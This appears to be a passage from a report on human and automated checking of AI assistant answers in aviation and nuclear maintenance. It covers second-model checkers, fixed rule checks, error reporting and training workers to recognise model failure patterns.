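Two accidents show how a mechanic and an inspector can share a failure even without an AI assistant. Before the Air Midwest crash, the inspector who approved the elevator rigging was also overseeing the mechanic, and had agreed to skip the steps. In December 2011, a sightseeing helicopter crashed near Las Vegas, killing all five people on board. *Procedural Compliance in Aviation Maintenance* (Key, Schroeder and colleagues, 2022) describes how a mechanic had reused a worn self-locking nut and had either badly fitted or left out the split pin that secures it. The inspection afterwards didn't catch this. Both the mechanic and the inspector were working an earlier shift than usual without enough time to adjust, and the work cards did not set out clear steps for the installation or the inspection.

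So the two people who signed separately were both tired and relied on the same paperwork. If they also consulted the same assistant, they would have a third thing in common. The US Department of Energy's handbook *Performance-Based Operations Assessment Overview* (2014) lists points for assessors to consider, including whether independent verification is "truly performed independently". At a site that uses an assistant, an assessor could ask what the inspector read before inspecting the work.

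A functional test is usually the most independent check, because a machine with a serious fault tends to behave wrongly whatever anyone has read. But the technician still needs to know what counts as a pass. If the assistant supplied both the wrong alarm limit and the expected test result, the alarm will sound where the technician expects and the test will appear to pass. The limits for the test should therefore come from the approved document. The test also comes too late to protect a worker who loosens a bolt on a pressurised pump.

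### Deciding before seeing the answer

One way to reduce dependence on AI is to have people reach their own conclusion first. In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, Stein (2026) recommends that, for the most important nuclear safety reviews, a qualified reviewer form an initial judgement before seeing the AI's output. Stein doesn't cite a trial of this rule, and most of the evidence for it shows how strongly advice can pull people away from a correct judgement.

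Some of the medical studies in Stein's review recorded clinicians' answers before and after they received automated advice. In 6 to 11 percent of these consultations, the clinician replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. In cockpit simulations, pilots shut down an engine because of a false automated alert after saying they wouldn't. Deciding first therefore doesn't protect a good decision if the same person can quietly change it. The studies don't show whether the clinicians would have done worse if they had seen the advice first.

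A stricter version would have the technician type the value from the manual before the assistant displays its own. Software would compare the two and require a second person to resolve any difference. This would leave a record of the original reading and catch a technician who remembers 45 when the manual gives 54, provided the technician checks the manual. But it is only a proposal, and it works much better for a single number than for a list of steps.

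It also removes most of the reason for having an assistant restate the procedure, since the worker has to find and read the page anyway. Stein would limit the rule to cases where an undetected error is serious enough to justify it. In maintenance, it may be more practical to let the worker use the assistant normally and have the inspector look up the critical values without it.

Stein also recommends linking every AI finding to the document it depends on. This should make checking faster, but it only helps people who open the link. The closest evidence comes from a large randomised study of AI explanations, in which a deliberately biased AI lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the AI also explained its output, accuracy fell by 9.1 points, and the difference was not significant. A link to an approved page could work better than an explanation, because the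 model that made the error didn't write the page, but this needs testing.

If a link opens the manual at one highlighted sentence, the worker may read only that sentence and miss a caution several pages later, like the one for the GIA63 unit. It seems safer to open the procedure at its heading and mark every warning up to the next heading.

### A second model and fixed rules

Because inspectors are expensive, another language model could be used to check each answer. Hildebrandt suggests a similar approach for nuclear safety analysis, in which a model would produce small, structured outputs for a second model, a person or a simple program to inspect. The proposal includes no measurements, and its value depends largely on whether the second model makes the same errors as the first.

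A second model might repeat the first one's error for several reasons. If both models receive the same five pages, both will miss a caution on the sixth. If the collection contains a superseded page, both may rely on it. Models from different companies can also have similar tendencies because they were trained on similar text. On Brooker and Hughes's question about the safety cone, a vote among the models would have produced the wrong answer by a large majority.

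But a second model doesn't have to share everything with the first. In the antenna case, a checker that only looked for support in the five retrieved pages could have found that none gave removal steps. It would do better still if it ran its own search and didn't see the worker's original wording, so that "It's 45, right?" didn't influence both models.

A company can measure how much the errors overlap by adapting Yang and Park's method. Suppose, for example, that the second model accepts 20 percent of wrong answers that people have written for the test, but 44 percent of the first model's real errors. The share of the first model's errors that it repeats is then (0.44 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20), or 30 percent, which is between the handbook's moderate and high levels. The calculation assumes that the two sets of errors are equally hard to spot, so the company would need to match them for difficulty.

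False alarms could be a bigger obstacle. In Shao and colleagues' test on laboratory protocols, GPT-6 Luna found 57 percent of the faulty steps but also flagged 43 percent of the correct protocols. At those rates, it would catch about 114 of the 200 misreadings among the 10,000 answers in the base calculation and raise about 4,200 false alarms. Workers would soon learn to dismiss its alarms. A checker that can see the manual page should do much better, but a company should still measure false alarms before it lets a second model interrupt work.

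Fixed rules are a useful addition because they fail in different ways from language models. An ordinary program can carry out checks such as these:

- Every number and part number in the answer appears, character for character, on the cited page.
- Every quantity has a unit, and the units in a calculation produce the unit of the result.
- The cited page is the current revision and covers the aircraft on the work order.
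- Every warning and caution in the cited procedure appears in the answer, before its step.

The part-number rule would reject A211-8C if the page gave only A211-8D. The unit rule would have exposed the fuel error on the Air Canada 767 if someone had labelled the factor correctly, because litres multiplied by pounds per litre give pounds, not kilograms. A rule can also require every answer about a torque to include a number, so the assistant can't reply with only "Yes, that's correct."

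These rules catch only some errors. A torque value from the wrong row of the right table would pass because the number is on the page. "Open the hatch and vent the tank" would also pass, even if the tank must be vented first, because the instruction contains no numbers to check. The program also needs good data on revisions and serial numbers, and it can reject correct answers because of formatting differences. Fixed rules are therefore best for checking the values that people find hardest to compare by eye, while a person or a second model checks the meaning.

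The response to a failed check matters as much as the check itself. Hildebrandt proposes that a model stop and report the problem when a source is missing or conflicts with another. A worker might then see a message that the assistant couldn't confirm the torque, with a link to the procedure. If the software instead keeps requesting new answers until one passes, it may accept an error that the rules can't detect.

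### Reporting a misreading

When a worker finds a wrong answer, the error could have come from the assistant, the manual or both. Someone who knows the job has to check whether the answer matches the manual and whether the manual is right for the machine being worked on.

| Does the answer match the page? | Is the page right for this machine? | What to correct |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The assistant's search, instructions or model |
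| Yes | No, it contains an error | The manual, and the assistant's answers until the revision arrives |
| Yes | No, it covers another version | The assistant's index and applicability records |
| No | No | Both, starting with the manual |
| Yes | Yes | Perhaps the wording, if the worker misunderstood it |

The person who runs the assistant usually can't change the manual. Corrections to an aircraft manual have to go to the manufacturer or through the airline's engineering department, and corrections in a plant go through its process for changing procedures, which can take months. Meanwhile, the company can block the assistant from answering questions about the faulty page, or have it show an approved notice first. The company shouldn't quietly give the assistant the corrected value, because the assistant would then disagree with the approved manual, and a careful worker who compared the two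 would report the correct answer as a misreading.

Reporting a suspected error should take only a few seconds. The software can save the question, the answer, the pages the model received, their revision and the model version, so the worker only has to mark what looks wrong. For a critical item, someone should then search the log for everyone who received the same answer and check their machines. This is more urgent than working out why the model made the error.

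Hildebrandt recommends sorting reviewers' corrections by type of failure and testing any change to the model's instructions before adopting it. A company could treat reports about a procedure assistant the same way.

Workers may not report many of an assistant's errors, as the undocumented corrections in Hobbs's survey suggest. Someone who corrects an assistant has no colleague to protect, which may make reporting easier, but they may be embarrassed to have followed its answer. A company can at least promise not to punish workers for following a wrong answer and tell them what it changed because of their reports.

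The number of error reports can fall because the assistant has improved or because people have stopped checking. Stein suggests occasionally inserting deliberate errors and recording how many the reviewers detect. In maintenance, these errors belong in a training exercise, or in an answer that a supervisor will intercept before anyone touches the machine. If workers find fewer of the planted errors each year, a fall in reports probably reflects weaker checking.

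The reports can also help workers decide where to concentrate their checking. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) proposes two measures for deciding which failure patterns to teach. Coverage is the share of all the model's errors that fit the pattern. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers that fit the pattern divided by the number of right ones that do. Suppose a test produces 50 misreadings, 20 of which involve tables that continue on a second page, and the assistant answers 60 other questions about such tables correctly. The coverage is 40 percent (20/50) and the error ratio is 0.33 (20/60). Reports alone can't provide the error ratio because they don't include correct answers.

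Stringham and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5, but suggest that a lower one could make sense where errors are serious. In their user study, people who learned a model's failure patterns became better at predicting when it would be wrong. In an earlier experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo, such teaching did not make people's final answers more accurate, possibly because people can recognise a doubtful answer without being able to work out the right one. A technician with the manual open has an advantage because the manual usually contains the right answer.
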